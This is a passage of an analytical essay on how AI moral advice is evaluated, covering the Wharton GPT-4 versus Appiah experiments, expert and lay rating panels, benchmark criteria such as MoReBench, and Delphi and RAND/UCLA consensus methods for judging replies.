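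Meincke and colleagues avoided this problem by using letters that the *Times* published after GPT-4's release. Their paper is the journal version of the Wharton experiment and adds a second, larger experiment. It reports 69 MBA students, where the 2023 working paper reported 90. Some raters scored single replies about equally. Others saw both replies to a letter, without their sources, and chose the more useful one. Lay raters chose GPT-4's reply 59.6% of the time and the students chose it 51.3% of the time, with the ethics experts in between. The rate for all three groups together was 57%.

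### Tied scores and a 60% choice rate

People scored GPT-4 and Appiah about equally, yet chose one of them almost 60% of the time. Part of the explanation is that the difference in scores was estimated imprecisely. GPT-4's average was 0.11 points higher than Appiah's on the seven-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.48. The scores are therefore compatible with anything from a small lead for Appiah to a lead of nearly half a point for GPT-4.

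We can work out roughly how big a lead the choices imply. Suppose each reader who compares the two replies sees some difference in usefulness between them, and that these differences follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. Readers choose GPT-4 whenever the difference is in its favour, so

share choosing GPT-4 = Φ(m/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A share of 57% requires m/s to be about 0.18.

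The value of s depends on how strongly a reader's opinions of the two replies are correlated. Scores in this experiment had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If the two opinions are uncorrelated, s is 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points, and m is 0.37 points. If their correlation is 0.5, perhaps because some people rate everything generously, s is 1.5 and m is 0.26. Both values of m lie inside the interval. A lead of 0.26 to 0.37 points is therefore enough to produce the choices, but the scoring half of the experiment was too small to detect it.

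The same calculation for the lay raters' 59.6% gives a lead of 0.36 to 0.52 points. This is at the top of the interval or just beyond it, although an interval for the lay raters alone would be wider.

A choice also doesn't show how strongly someone prefers one reply. If 60 of 100 readers rate GPT-4's reply one point higher and the other 40 rate Appiah's a point and a half higher, the average scores are identical, but GPT-4 wins 60% of the choices. That result would be misleading if the 40 included most of the readers who had been through something like the letter-writer's trouble, because the choice rate would favor GPT-4 when most people with relevant experience preferred Appiah's reply.

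It may also matter that the scorers saw one reply to a letter and the choosers saw two. In 1996 the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. Those who saw only one dictionary offered more for a pristine copy with 10,000 entries than for a copy with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Those who saw both offered more for the bigger one, because the number of entries is hard to judge without another to compare it with. Similarly, a reader with two replies can notice that one covers a point the other leaves out. Most advice-seekers get a single reply from a chatbot, so the separate scores probably better reflect how they would feel about it.

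In the second experiment, 212 lay people read both replies blind, chose one and scored both, so their choices can be checked against their scores. They chose GPT-4 53.7% of the time and scored it 0.11 points higher. The formula above converts 53.7% to a lead of 0.14 to 0.20 points, which is well within the margin of error. With more data, both measures show a very small lead for GPT-4.

The 60% figure was probably too high. The first experiment's confidence interval for lay raters ran from about 53% to 68%, and the second experiment used the same letters and survey platform. Preferences also varied widely between letters. Under the statistical model that Meincke and colleagues fitted, blind readers would choose GPT-4 about 69% of the time for a letter one standard deviation above the average, and about 39% for a letter one below. With only twenty letters that differ this much, 53.7% is hard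 to distinguish from an even split.

### What changes when readers know the source

Those 212 people were one of three groups in the second experiment, which had 642 participants in all. Each person saw five letters.

| What the group saw | Participants | Chose AI | Chose the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter only | 219 | 27.4% | 72.6% |
| The letter and both replies, with sources named | 211 | 46.8% | 53.2% |
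| The letter and both replies, without sources | 212 | 53.7% | 46.3% |

Meincke and colleagues interpret the figures as a fall in *algorithm aversion*, people's reluctance to take even good advice from software. On this view, people distrust AI advice until they see how good it is, and still distrust it a little after that if they know it came from an AI.

The comparison between the second and third groups is sound because both read the same replies and answered the same question. Naming the sources lowered GPT-4's result by about seven percentage points. The scores also shifted toward Appiah, who led by 0.28 points with the sources named and trailed by 0.11 without them.

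The fall from 72.6% to 53.2% is harder to interpret because the question changed as well. The researchers asked the first group whether they would want advice from a human expert or a chatbot, and asked the other two groups which of two replies was more useful to the letter-writer. Someone could think the chatbot's reply more useful and still want a person to answer, perhaps because a person can be held to account or because they want somebody to hear them. Meincke and colleagues concede that the change of wording may explain some of the fall. They also report that a programming error removed the planned attention checks, leaving only a question that asked people to write the sum of 3 and 2 as a word. This is a lesser problem, because inattention would mostly add noise and make differences look smaller.

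Readers in the last group didn't know which reply was the algorithm's and liked Appiah's better, so the paper's abstract is also wrong to call their 46.3% a remaining level of aversion.

For four of the twenty letters, people favoured AI less after reading GPT-4's reply. These letters were less emotional than the others, and included one about moving unattended beach gear and another about paying admission to a Confederate historical site. Appiah told the writers plainly what to do, while GPT-4's replies were more abstract. GPT-4's success may therefore depend partly on letters about subjects such as infidelity, where readers could be content with a reply that explores the problem and leaves the decision open.

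Experiments with other kinds of text also find that the source matters. In *Me vs. the machine?*, people rated ChatGPT's advice more highly only when the researchers had not told them that ChatGPT wrote it. In one of the experiments, the raters believed that another participant had written it.

For *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two models of the GPT-3.5 generation. The scenarios included the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley kills one person and saves five, and the footbridge version, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man onto the track. Another 153 people then guessed whether each answer came from a human or an AI, and said whether they agreed with it. These raters identified the source correctly 64% of the time for the older model's set of answers and 71% of the time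 for the newer one's.

Overall, readers agreed less with answers they believed were AI-generated, regardless of who wrote them. But in the hardest cases, like the footbridge dilemma, they agreed more with the newer model's answers than with the humans'. They tended to assume that the answers they found acceptable were written by humans. Half of the agreement score was based on the verdict itself, so the model may have scored higher partly because of which side it took.

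Raters who aren't told who wrote a piece of advice can still guess, and the guess can affect their rating, so hiding the author's name doesn't guarantee a blind rating. Hardly any participants in the 2023 experiment by Aharoni and colleagues suspected a machine while rating, but they had little experience of chatbots. Readers who now see AI prose every day may be quicker to suspect it.

Blind ratings are the better test of the text, but it is also debatable whether they are the ratings we want. If the trust-fund husband asked a chatbot, he would know the advice came from one and might reasonably give its assurances about his spouse less weight. Reflective endorsement requires adequate information, which should probably include who is giving the advice. The seven points that GPT-4 lost may therefore reflect a mix of prejudice and sensible adjustment.

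### Marcus's objection to hurried raters

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, called it "wrongheaded" to assume that the average verdict of "crowd workers casually evaluating a situation" is more reliable than Appiah's judgment. He said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that hard dilemmas rarely have a clear right answer and that Appiah thinks about his replies at length. Someone reading quickly might have trouble accepting a conclusion that took real thought to reach.

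Haste alone does not explain the results, because raters read GPT-4's replies as quickly as Appiah's. Carelessness alone would make their answers noisier and closer to a tie. Haste would help GPT-4 only if it hurt Appiah more, as it might if his replies depend more on the reader following an argument. That is plausible, but the four letters on which GPT-4 did worse show that Appiah can also be the blunter of the two.

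The MBA students, who were unpaid volunteers, rushed more often than the crowd workers. Meincke and colleagues discarded any response that came within 20 seconds, which removed 15% of the students' responses and about 3% of the workers'. The students split almost evenly between GPT-4 and Appiah. If haste made people prefer GPT-4, one would expect the students to have preferred it more than the workers did, but the groups differ in too many other ways to be sure.

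Marcus has some support from medicine. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* summarises a study in which lay people found ChatGPT's answers about sleep more helpful than those of sleep specialists, while professionals found the specialists' answers more helpful. The lay raters may have missed something that training would have let them see. But professionals sometimes approve of AI answers too. The same paper cites a study in which medical professionals preferred AI answers to those of doctors, and another in which therapists found ChatGPT's relationship advice helpful and empathetic.

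The best reply to Marcus is that the raters don't have to be more reliable than Appiah. If the claim is only that ordinary readers find GPT-4's replies as useful as his, ordinary readers are the right people to ask. Most letter-writers are ordinary readers too, and advice they can't accept has at least a practical fault, however much thought went into it.

This seems right, but it defends only a modest claim. Dillion and her co-authors wrote that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning", as Scientific American quotes them, and quick ratings by strangers cannot establish that. The reply also doesn't help much with reflective endorsement. A letter-writer can reread an answer for weeks and may come to accept a conclusion that a stranger rejects in two minutes. One could test how much this matters by asking the same raters to score each answer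 immediately, then again some days later after writing down the best case against it. If Appiah did better against the model the second time, Marcus's suspicion would be correct.

### Old models and a newer experiment

All the models in these experiments are old, and developers have released several generations since. Howe, Aharoni and Meincke and their colleagues tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Dillion and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Garcia and colleagues published their paper in August 2026 but used models that predate GPT-4.

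A current model would probably beat Appiah by more than GPT-4 did, but it's hard to say what a bigger lead would mean. Newer models may understand the letters better. They have also had more training on what users approve of, which could raise ratings without making the advice any better for the people who follow it.

A more recent experiment differs by letting people discuss their own decision with the adviser. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity, and discussed it in a live chat with either another person or a language model. They preferred the model's advice, but neither adviser changed what they did with the money.

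These participants were advice-seekers rather than third-party raters, though the researchers had supplied the problem, a mild one. As far as their behaviour shows, their approval did not come from being persuaded. Perhaps they had already decided how much to give and enjoyed talking about it. People don't always prefer AI advice. The same paper cites economic-game experiments by Babin and Chauhan (2026) in which people preferred human advice and behaved more generously after receiving it.

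## How ethicists and other experts rate AI moral advice

Specialists may see faults in AI moral advice that untrained readers miss, but few researchers have consulted them, because ethicists are hard to recruit in large numbers. The panels are small, and in some studies the experts did not judge the advice.

### The Wharton expert panel

The 18 experts in the Wharton experiment were 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi. Meincke and colleagues report that 17 of them responded. Six scored replies one at a time. The other 11 chose between GPT-4's reply and Appiah's without knowing which was which, and they picked GPT-4's in 61 of 110 comparisons, or 55.5%.

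The published analysis reports this as an odds ratio of 1.23, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.51 to 3.00. The ratio is the chance that an expert picks GPT-4 divided by the chance that the expert picks Appiah, so 1 means an even split. The interval implies that experts could pick GPT-4 anywhere from 34% to 75% of the time, so their true preference could be for either one.

The interval includes 50%, so it doesn't establish a preference, but it also includes strong preferences in both directions, so it doesn't establish equality either. To show equality, the researchers would have had to choose the largest difference that would count as none, say five percentage points either way, and then find that the whole interval fell within that range. The paper nevertheless says that it "established" that experts find the two kinds of advice equally valuable.

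The interval is so wide because the 110 choices were not independent. Each expert made about ten choices, and someone who likes one adviser's manner will tend to like it in every letter. Independent choices would have given an interval from about 46% to 65%. The reported interval is about as wide as 20 independent choices would give. Showing that the experts' preference is within five points of an even split would take nearly 400 independent choices. If each expert's choices were as correlated as they were here, that would require roughly 2,100 actual choices, or more than 200 experts reading ten letters each.

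The six experts who scored single replies gave Appiah an average of 4.94 out of 7 and GPT-4 an average of 4.92. The comparison rests on 60 scores, and the margin of error is at least two-thirds of a point either way, so the quality of their advice could still differ.

Terwiesch and Meincke say they formed the panel mainly through their personal networks, which biased it against other religions and against experts outside universities. They doubt that another panel would have reached a fundamentally different result, but their interval is too wide to support that. They also describe the academics as experts in "ethics and decision-making", so some may have known more about how people decide than about what people ought to do. The experts who made choices took a median of 39 minutes, compared with 29 for the online lay raters, but that is still only about four minutes a letter.

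### Philosophers as writers, lay people as judges

Professional philosophers also took part in *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), but they wrote answers and did not rate any. In both experiments, lay people compared two answers to the same case and said which was better at identifying the morally relevant facts, weighing them, explaining why they mattered, reaching a clear conclusion, and pointing out what else one would need to know.

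| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 12 from published research | 12 new ones, with relevant facts among irrelevant details |
| Who wrote the answers | Six models and 22 lay people | Six models, 22 lay people and 12 philosophers |
| Who judged them | 590 lay people | 586 lay people |

In the first experiment, no model did significantly worse than the lay writers on any of the five counts, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. The leads were small. Kilov and colleagues give each source of answers a coefficient β, set at zero for the lay writers, so that

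chance of beating a lay answer = 1 / (1 + e^−β)

GPT-4o's highest coefficient was 0.33, for spotting relevant facts, which means judges would prefer its answer to a layperson's about 58% of the time.

Several models lost their advantage over the lay writers in the second experiment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for spotting relevant facts fell from 0.14 to −0.35, which means it went from winning 53% of comparisons with lay answers to winning 41%. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model also did significantly worse than the lay writers. None of the models differed significantly from the lay writers in giving reasons or drawing conclusions.

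Kilov and colleagues argue that published cases make the morally relevant facts easy to spot, because they leave out irrelevant details and use words like "steal" that make the moral issue obvious. Models may also have seen these cases in training. MLO's *Potential medical ethics errors in AI* describes a related failure in medicine, where models given altered versions of well-known ethics cases usually fell back on the familiar answers. People who bring their own problems to a chatbot will probably include irrelevant details and mention the important fact only in passing. The models in these experiments are now several generations old, though, and newer ones may well be better at finding that fact.

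The philosophers did no better than the lay writers on any measure, which surprised the researchers. Philosophers may handle everyday problems no better than other people, or they may handle them better in ways that untrained judges can't recognize. The selection process may also have favored the lay writers, because the researchers used each group's best answer to each case, choosing from three by philosophers but about five by lay people. Asking a second group of philosophers to judge the same pairs would have helped to separate these explanations.

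### Ethicists on clinical advice

Ethicists have done more of the judging in medicine, where hospitals already employ them as advisers. Balas, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the potential utility of AI large language models for medical ethics*, had six ethicists score GPT-4's responses to eight difficult cases. The responses averaged 4.1 out of 5, with the highest scores for technical clarity (4.7) and non-technical clarity (4.4) and the lowest for depth and acceptability (3.8 each). Without the two clarity scores, the average would have been about 3.9. The ethicists scored only GPT-4, so we don't know how a hospital ethics committee would have scored on the same scale.

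The experts' comments are more useful than their average rating. In *From bytes to bedside* (2023), Balas writes that GPT-4 identified the main ethical concerns but sometimes equated a patient's emotional state with their capacity to make decisions. A lay reader could easily take this mistake for compassion, but it is serious. A terrified patient may understand the options well and be entitled to refuse treatment, and advice that treats fear as incapacity could give a doctor grounds for overruling the refusal.

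The ethicists did not agree closely about the scores. Their intraclass correlation was 0.54, with an interval from 0.30 to 0.71, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This statistic measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the responses. Ferrario and Biller-Andorno (2024) gave their view in the subtitle of a reply, "useful but not expert". By May 2025 the medical ethicist Daniel Sokol was more positive, calling ChatGPT "a credible ethics adviser" in *Meet your new medical ethicist*, though he still recommended a human second opinion on important matters.

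A later evaluation, *Exploring the medical ethical limitations of GPT-4 in clinical decision-making scenarios*, used only two raters, under a committee of one clinician and one ethicist. The raters scored relevance, succinctness, practicability and clarity out of 5. The researchers averaged the two scores unless they differed by more than two points, so a 2 and a 4 would become a 3 without discussion. None of the four criteria measures whether the advice is right, although a separate sentence-by-sentence check covered ethical principles.

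Professional raters' preferences are also linked to who they think wrote the advice. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists compared psychological advice by experts and by an AI. They could not reliably tell the two apart, and they favoured the AI's advice. Yet 93.55% of them preferred whichever advice they believed an expert had written. As with lay readers, it is unclear whether they rated advice lower because they suspected an AI had written it, or attributed advice to an expert because they liked it.

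### The case for moral expertise

We need a reason to think that training in ethics improves moral judgment before we give ethicists' ratings more weight than other people's. Peter Singer offered one in "Moral Experts" (1972), when many philosophers held that telling people what to do was not their job. He argued that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and who has "ample time to gather information and think about it", should reach sound conclusions more often than someone with neither advantage (quoted in Schuster and Kilov, 2025, *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*).

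Singer's argument is persuasive, but only part of it applies to a rating panel. People who have studied consent for years will probably notice when an adviser has muddled it. The Wharton experts had the training, but they spent about four minutes on each letter and could not gather information, for example by asking the trust-fund husband why his family wanted the money kept secret.

Sarah McGrath has raised a different difficulty, which is that we have no independent way to check who the moral experts are. Schuster and Kilov compare ethics with dermatology. If two dermatologists disagree about a mole, a biopsy can settle the matter, and over the years we can learn which of them to trust. Nothing comparable settles a dispute between two ethicists about whether the husband must confess.

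McGrath's difficulty is less severe for reflective endorsement than for moral correctness. If an ethicist predicts that the husband will still accept an answer in a year, someone can check by asking the husband then. So we could in principle test whether ethicists predict endorsement better than lay people do, but none of the expert panels described here did so.

Alison Hills's objection would apply even if we could identify the experts. In "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), she describes Eleanor, who accepts that eating meat is wrong purely because a reliable friend tells her so. Eleanor may have a true belief, and even knowledge, but she doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong. She couldn't explain it or work out whether wearing leather shoes is wrong too. Hills argues that we have good reason to seek this understanding, and that deferring to an expert doesn't provide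 it. She doesn't object to taking advice if the person who receives it weighs the reasons and uses them to reach a conclusion.

Emergencies are a possible objection to Hills. A doctor who must decide tonight whether to keep a patient on a ventilator may do better to trust a good ethicist than to seek understanding. But most letters to an advice column are not about emergencies. The husband has kept his secret for fifteen years and can take another week to think. If he confesses only because an expert told him to, he will have little to say when his spouse asks why he is telling the truth now. He would therefore gain less from an ethicist's approval of the verdict "tell your spouse" than from the reasons behind it.

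### Order effects and disagreement among experts

If Singer is right, irrelevant features of a case should sway trained people less. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested one such feature, the order in which people read cases. They gave professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities pairs of similar cases, including the trolley and footbridge problems, and varied which came first. People who have just considered pushing a man off a footbridge tend to judge diverting the trolley more harshly than people who consider the trolley first.

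The order of the cases shifted the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's, and it also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. This did not reduce the effect, and philosophers who reported expertise on the issue were just as susceptible.

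These experiments leave open whether philosophers make better moral judgments than other people overall, because order is only one influence on judgment and trolley problems are not typical of moral life. The Wharton researchers chose the letters at random and randomized the order of the two replies, so order effects would mostly add noise to their comparison. An expert's verdict on a single reply is more vulnerable, because it may depend partly on the letter the expert read just before.

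Disagreement between experts is a bigger problem. In 1993 Ellen Fox and Carol Stocking published a survey of ethics consultants, whom hospitals call in when a treatment decision raises a moral question. Fox and Stocking described a patient in a persistent vegetative state, varied the circumstances, and asked what each consultant would recommend about life-prolonging treatment. Consultants given the same facts often made different recommendations.

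In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) found similar disagreement among physicians. They wrote 50 cases and asked 25 physicians to choose between two medically reasonable recommendations for each, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. The physicians' agreement was 0.244 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. In 24 cases, neither option got more than 70% of the votes. The researchers designed the cases to be divisive, so physicians would presumably agree more in ordinary practice.

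Each language model in the same experiment answered every case ten times, and 11 of the 12 models gave the same recommendation all ten times in the typical case. When physicians disagree about a case, such a model's approval rating depends heavily on who is on the panel. Suppose that 60% of physicians favour discharge and researchers recruit six at random. There is about an 18% chance that most of the six will favour the involuntary hold, and a 28% chance that they will split three to three. The same recommendation could therefore pass with one panel and fail with another, even if neither panel made a mistake.

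### MedEthEx and agreement with one expert

An early computer program shows this dependence especially clearly. MedEthEx, which Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen described in 2006, was a prototype adviser for doctors facing problems such as a patient who refuses treatment. According to Schuster and Kilov, a medical ethicist went through a series of cases, assessed how strongly each possible response bore on four duties, and said which response was right. The duties were respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. The program then worked out a rule that reproduced all of the ethicist's verdicts and applied it to new cases.

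MedEthEx needed one definite answer for every training case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best, it could predict what its trainer would say.

Now suppose that the program succeeded perfectly, so that the ethicist who trained it approved of all its advice. A second ethicist, who gives more weight to autonomy and disagrees with the trainer about one case in four, would approve of 75%. Since both would be rating the same advice, the 25-point gap would come entirely from the difference between the two ethicists. The trainer's 100% approval would be evidence that the advice was good only if we already had reason to trust the trainer.

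*Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* describes a clinical-ethics algorithm that human ethicists disagreed with about 25% of the time, and the bioethicist Craig Klugman asks what should happen in those cases. It would help to know how often the ethicists disagreed with one another, because a similar rate would mean the algorithm differed from them no more than they differed among themselves.

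The Wharton experiment has a milder version of the problem, although no single ethicist trained GPT-4. GPT-4 copied Appiah's style, and the researchers think it highly likely that its training data included his earlier work. If the academics on the panel shared much of Appiah's outlook, that may be partly why they approved of both advisers. A panel with more pastors, or with some imams, might have liked both less.

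For *MoReBench* (2025), Chiu, Lee and colleagues recruited 53 people with training in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 cases. An AI judge checks how many of the criteria a model's reasoning meets. Despite the size of the panel, the score for each case reflects the views of about two people, because one expert wrote the criteria and another reviewed them.

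Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that these views often influenced the criteria. Under the benchmark's own instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include and not depend on one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar used AI models to check 11,450 of the criteria and found that 44% broke this rule. After the checking models rewrote those criteria, the average score of the 13 models tested rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

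Some of that rise probably comes from removing an unfair penalty on answers that didn't follow a particular philosopher's reasoning. But the looser criteria are also easier to meet. Under the rewritten criteria, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0, and the much more capable GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. The gap is so small that the test may now be too easy to reveal much about either model.

### What ethicists can and cannot certify

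Experts agree much more on narrow questions, such as whether an answer considers the patient's family, than on what the patient should do. When two experts checked whether responses met specific *MoReBench* criteria, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.75, compared with 0.244 for the physicians on what to recommend. The comparison is loose because the cases and exact statistics differ, but the gap is large.

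Raters also seem to agree reasonably well when they check inferences. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for artificial moral assistants, AI systems meant to help people deliberate. They used a pool of eight annotators, described only as graduate students and above, who may not all have been philosophers. The annotators' agreement was 0.68 when judging reasoning that derives a specific rule from a general value, and 0.70 when judging reasoning that applies the rule to an action. The models tested were generally weaker at deriving rules than at applying them.

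In one example, a woman named Clara discovers that her father has been defrauding elderly people. An AI-generated argument that was supposed to interpret the value of loyalty concludes that loyalty should not come at the expense of justice. It got the lowest possible score. Many people would accept the conclusion, but it doesn't follow from loyalty.

Approving the reasoning does not establish that the conclusion is right, because a sensible conclusion can rest on a bad argument and opposed conclusions can both have good ones. Chiu and colleagues had experts write high-quality essays on opposite sides of 30 *MoReBench* cases. The two sets scored almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.55. Thirty cases are too few to rule out a modest bias towards one side, but the criteria evidently reward careful handling of a problem regardless of the conclusion reached.

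An ethicist could check GPT-4's reply to the trust-fund husband in this way. The reply fails to consider the invented job, and its assurance about his spouse's love rests on a bad inference. The husband would probably want to know about both faults before acting on the advice.

The ethicist can't confirm that the letter writer would accept the corrected answer. That depends on what he thinks a marriage is for, how much of his family's anger he can bear, and what he knows about his spouse that isn't in the letter. An ethicist who talked with him for several hours might make a good guess, but training in ethics gives little insight into these things from a page of text.

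Finding missed considerations may not remain a job for experts. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to write their own criteria, the models covered 84% to 89% of what was on the philosophers' lists. They also raised many points that the philosophers had left out. The measure was probably lenient, since a very small model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, reached 81%, and another AI did the scoring. Still, a model that can write a good list when asked may leave out half of it when giving advice, so a chatbot could check its own draft for missed considerations before the husband sees it.

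Ethicists' corrections would be most informative if researchers shared them with the advice-seeker. Researchers could record the husband's rating of GPT-4's reply, show him what an ethicist thinks it missed, and ask him to rate it again a few weeks later. If he still approved, that would be better evidence of reflective endorsement than a high score from him or the ethicist alone.

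## Delphi methods and consensus panels as a model for judging answers

An expert who rates an answer alone, and only once, never hears about the fault a colleague found in it. The *Delphi method* gets round this by having a panel rate the same thing several times, anonymously. Between rounds, the organisers show everyone how the others rated it and why. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, trace it to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, where researchers devised it around 1950 to forecast technological and social developments. Medicine has been its biggest user since the 1980s. (An AI system called Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021 to predict people's moral judgments, is unrelated.)

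### How a Delphi panel reaches a verdict

Organisers applying the method to GPT-4's reply to the trust-fund husband would first choose a panel. Khodyakov and colleagues note that Delphi studies now count experience, as well as technical knowledge, as expertise, so a philosopher, a marriage counsellor and someone who once kept a large secret from a spouse could all serve. Panels in the health sciences average about 15 members, according to *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* (2026).

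Each panellist rates the reply alone and writes down their reasons. The organisers remove the names and send everyone a summary of the range of scores and the reasons, so that panellists can compare their own scores with the group's. The panellists then confirm their scores or change them. Because nobody knows whose reasons they are reading, a young pastor who gave the reply a 3 cannot defer to a famous philosopher who scored it differently.

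The rounds continue until the scores stop changing, the panel reaches consensus, or the planned number of rounds is over. Waiting for the scores to stop changing can show that a disagreement is lasting, for example when half the panel settles at 2 and half at 8. Organisers who stop at the first sign of consensus may miss that another round would have split the panel again. They also have to define consensus, often as a minimum share of the panel, such as 70%, whose scores fall within a certain range.

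### Methods that put the panel in a room

In the *nominal group technique*, participants write down their ideas about a question, take turns presenting them, discuss them, and then rank them individually. This is a good way to find out what a reply to the husband should mention, but it is less suited to judging a finished reply.

In a *consensus conference*, of the kind the US National Institutes of Health developed for medical technologies, physicians, researchers and consumers meet, often for two days or more, until they agree on a written statement. The need to agree encourages holdouts to give in and drafters to be vague. A conference on the husband's letter could probably agree quickly that honesty is important in a marriage and that timing matters too, but such a statement would not help him much.

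The *RAND/UCLA appropriateness method* is the most useful of these for judging advice, because it doesn't require agreement. Researchers developed it in the 1980s to find out whether patients were having operations they didn't need and missing ones they did. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes the procedure. Panellists read a review of the evidence, then rate an operation for many specific kinds of patient, from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). They first do this at home, then meet for a day or two to discuss the cases on which they differed, and individually rate every case again.

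The operation is rated appropriate for a case if the panel's median is 7 to 9, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3. But if the panel disagrees too much, the case counts as uncertain whatever the median. Fitch and colleagues want the second round to separate "real" disagreement from "artifactual" disagreement caused by tiredness or misunderstanding. If panellists have been picturing different patients, which is a common misunderstanding, the moderator can split the case in two and have the panel rate each version.

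### Nine panellists and one reply

Suppose nine panellists use this scale to rate GPT-4's reply to the husband, where 9 means the reply would do him far more good than harm. The scores below are invented.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Second round | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |

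The median is 7 both times, while the average distance from it falls from 2.2 points to 1.1. Whether the panel has approved the reply depends on the rule. The first two rules in the next table are simple consensus thresholds. The others count the median of 7 as approval unless the panelists disagree, and each uses a definition of disagreement that Fitch and colleagues describe.

| Rule | First round | Second round |
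|---|---|---|
| At least two-thirds of the panel must score it 7 or more | Fails (56%) | Passes (67%) |
| At least 70% must score it 7 or more | Fails | Fails |
| Disagreement means at least three scores of 1–3 and three of 7–9 (the "classic" rule) | Uncertain | Appropriate |
| Disagreement means at least one score of 1–3 and one of 7–9 | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Disagreement means at least one 1 and one 9 | Appropriate | Appropriate |
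| Disagreement means a wide gap between the 30th and 70th percentiles | Appropriate | Appropriate |

The last rule needs some arithmetic. The gap counts as wide if it is greater than

2.35 + 1.5 × (distance from 5 to the midpoint of the gap)

In the first round the two percentiles are 4.2 and 8.0, so the gap is 3.8 points and its midpoint is 6.1. The limit is therefore 2.35 + 1.5 × 1.1, or 4.0. The gap is just below it, so the rule does not classify the panel as disagreeing. The rule was designed to match the classic one while working for panels of any size. In initial tests the two gave the same result in about 98% of 5,566 medical cases, so it is unusual for them to differ as they do here.

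An organiser who had seen the scores could pick a rule that led to approval of the reply or one that didn't, and either choice would look respectable. The only real protection is to fix the rule before anyone sees the scores. The classic rule is a sensible default for advice because one or two objections don't block a verdict, but objections from a third of the panel do.

### Whether reasons or conformity closed the gap

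The narrower spread in the second round could mean that the panellists learned from one another, or that the outliers no longer wanted to stand apart from the group. The direction in which people moved is a clue. Suppose A, B and C had objected that the reply ignores the invented job and makes a promise about the spouse's love that GPT-4 can't back up, while the high scorers had praised its kindness and its clear advice to confess. The objections are reasons to lower a score, so if they had been the main cause of the change, the high scorers would have moved the most. But F, H and I came down by three points in total, while A, B and C went up by six.

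A, B and C might have had a good reason to raise their scores. Someone could have pointed out that the job is bound to come up once the husband mentions the money, so the omission matters less than they thought. If their second-round comments mention this, they were probably persuaded, but if they only repeat the original objection, they more likely conformed.

Some scores would change even without feedback. If a person's scores on two different days have a correlation of 0.7, someone who gave a 2 when the panel's average was 6.1 would give about 3.2 on the second try, because extreme scores tend to be partly accidental. That would be enough to explain A's change but not the change in the whole panel, because chance also moves people away from the middle, and the overall spread should stay about the same.

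An experiment could separate the causes more clearly. The organisers would randomly assign a large group of panellists to see only the spread of scores, only the reasons, or nothing before rating the reply again. If scores moved closer together among those who saw only the spread, reading other panellists' reasons could not have caused it. The organisers could also ask everyone for a private score a month later. Panellists who had merely gone along with the group would be more likely to return towards their original scores.

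A bolder test is to give participants false scores. In a Delphi study published in 1971, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant asked people in Virginia to rate goals for schools of education. Participants rated one goal below average, but the researchers told them it had received a high rating. In the next round, participants rated it well above average. Argument cannot have produced this change, because they were responding to support that did not exist.

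Moving towards the group can be reasonable, since a panellist who learns that six thoughtful people disagree with her has some reason to suspect she has missed something. But if she changes her score for that reason, it partly reflects theirs, and the panel's errors become more correlated. First-round scores are therefore the right ones for counting independent opinions, while the second round is better for finding out which objections panellists still hold after discussion.

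Moderators can reduce the pressure when a panel meets in person. Fitch and colleagues advise against asking an outlier "Why did you rate this indication differently from everybody else?" and suggest "What are your thoughts here?" instead. Sometimes the outlier has made a mistake, and sometimes the difference of opinion remains. Fitch and colleagues think good leadership can largely control the bias that the inventors of Delphi feared in face-to-face groups. Still, anonymous scoring is probably safer for questions about marriage and loyalty, where disagreeing with a colleague can feel like criticising how they live.

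### Agreement on cases without agreement on principles

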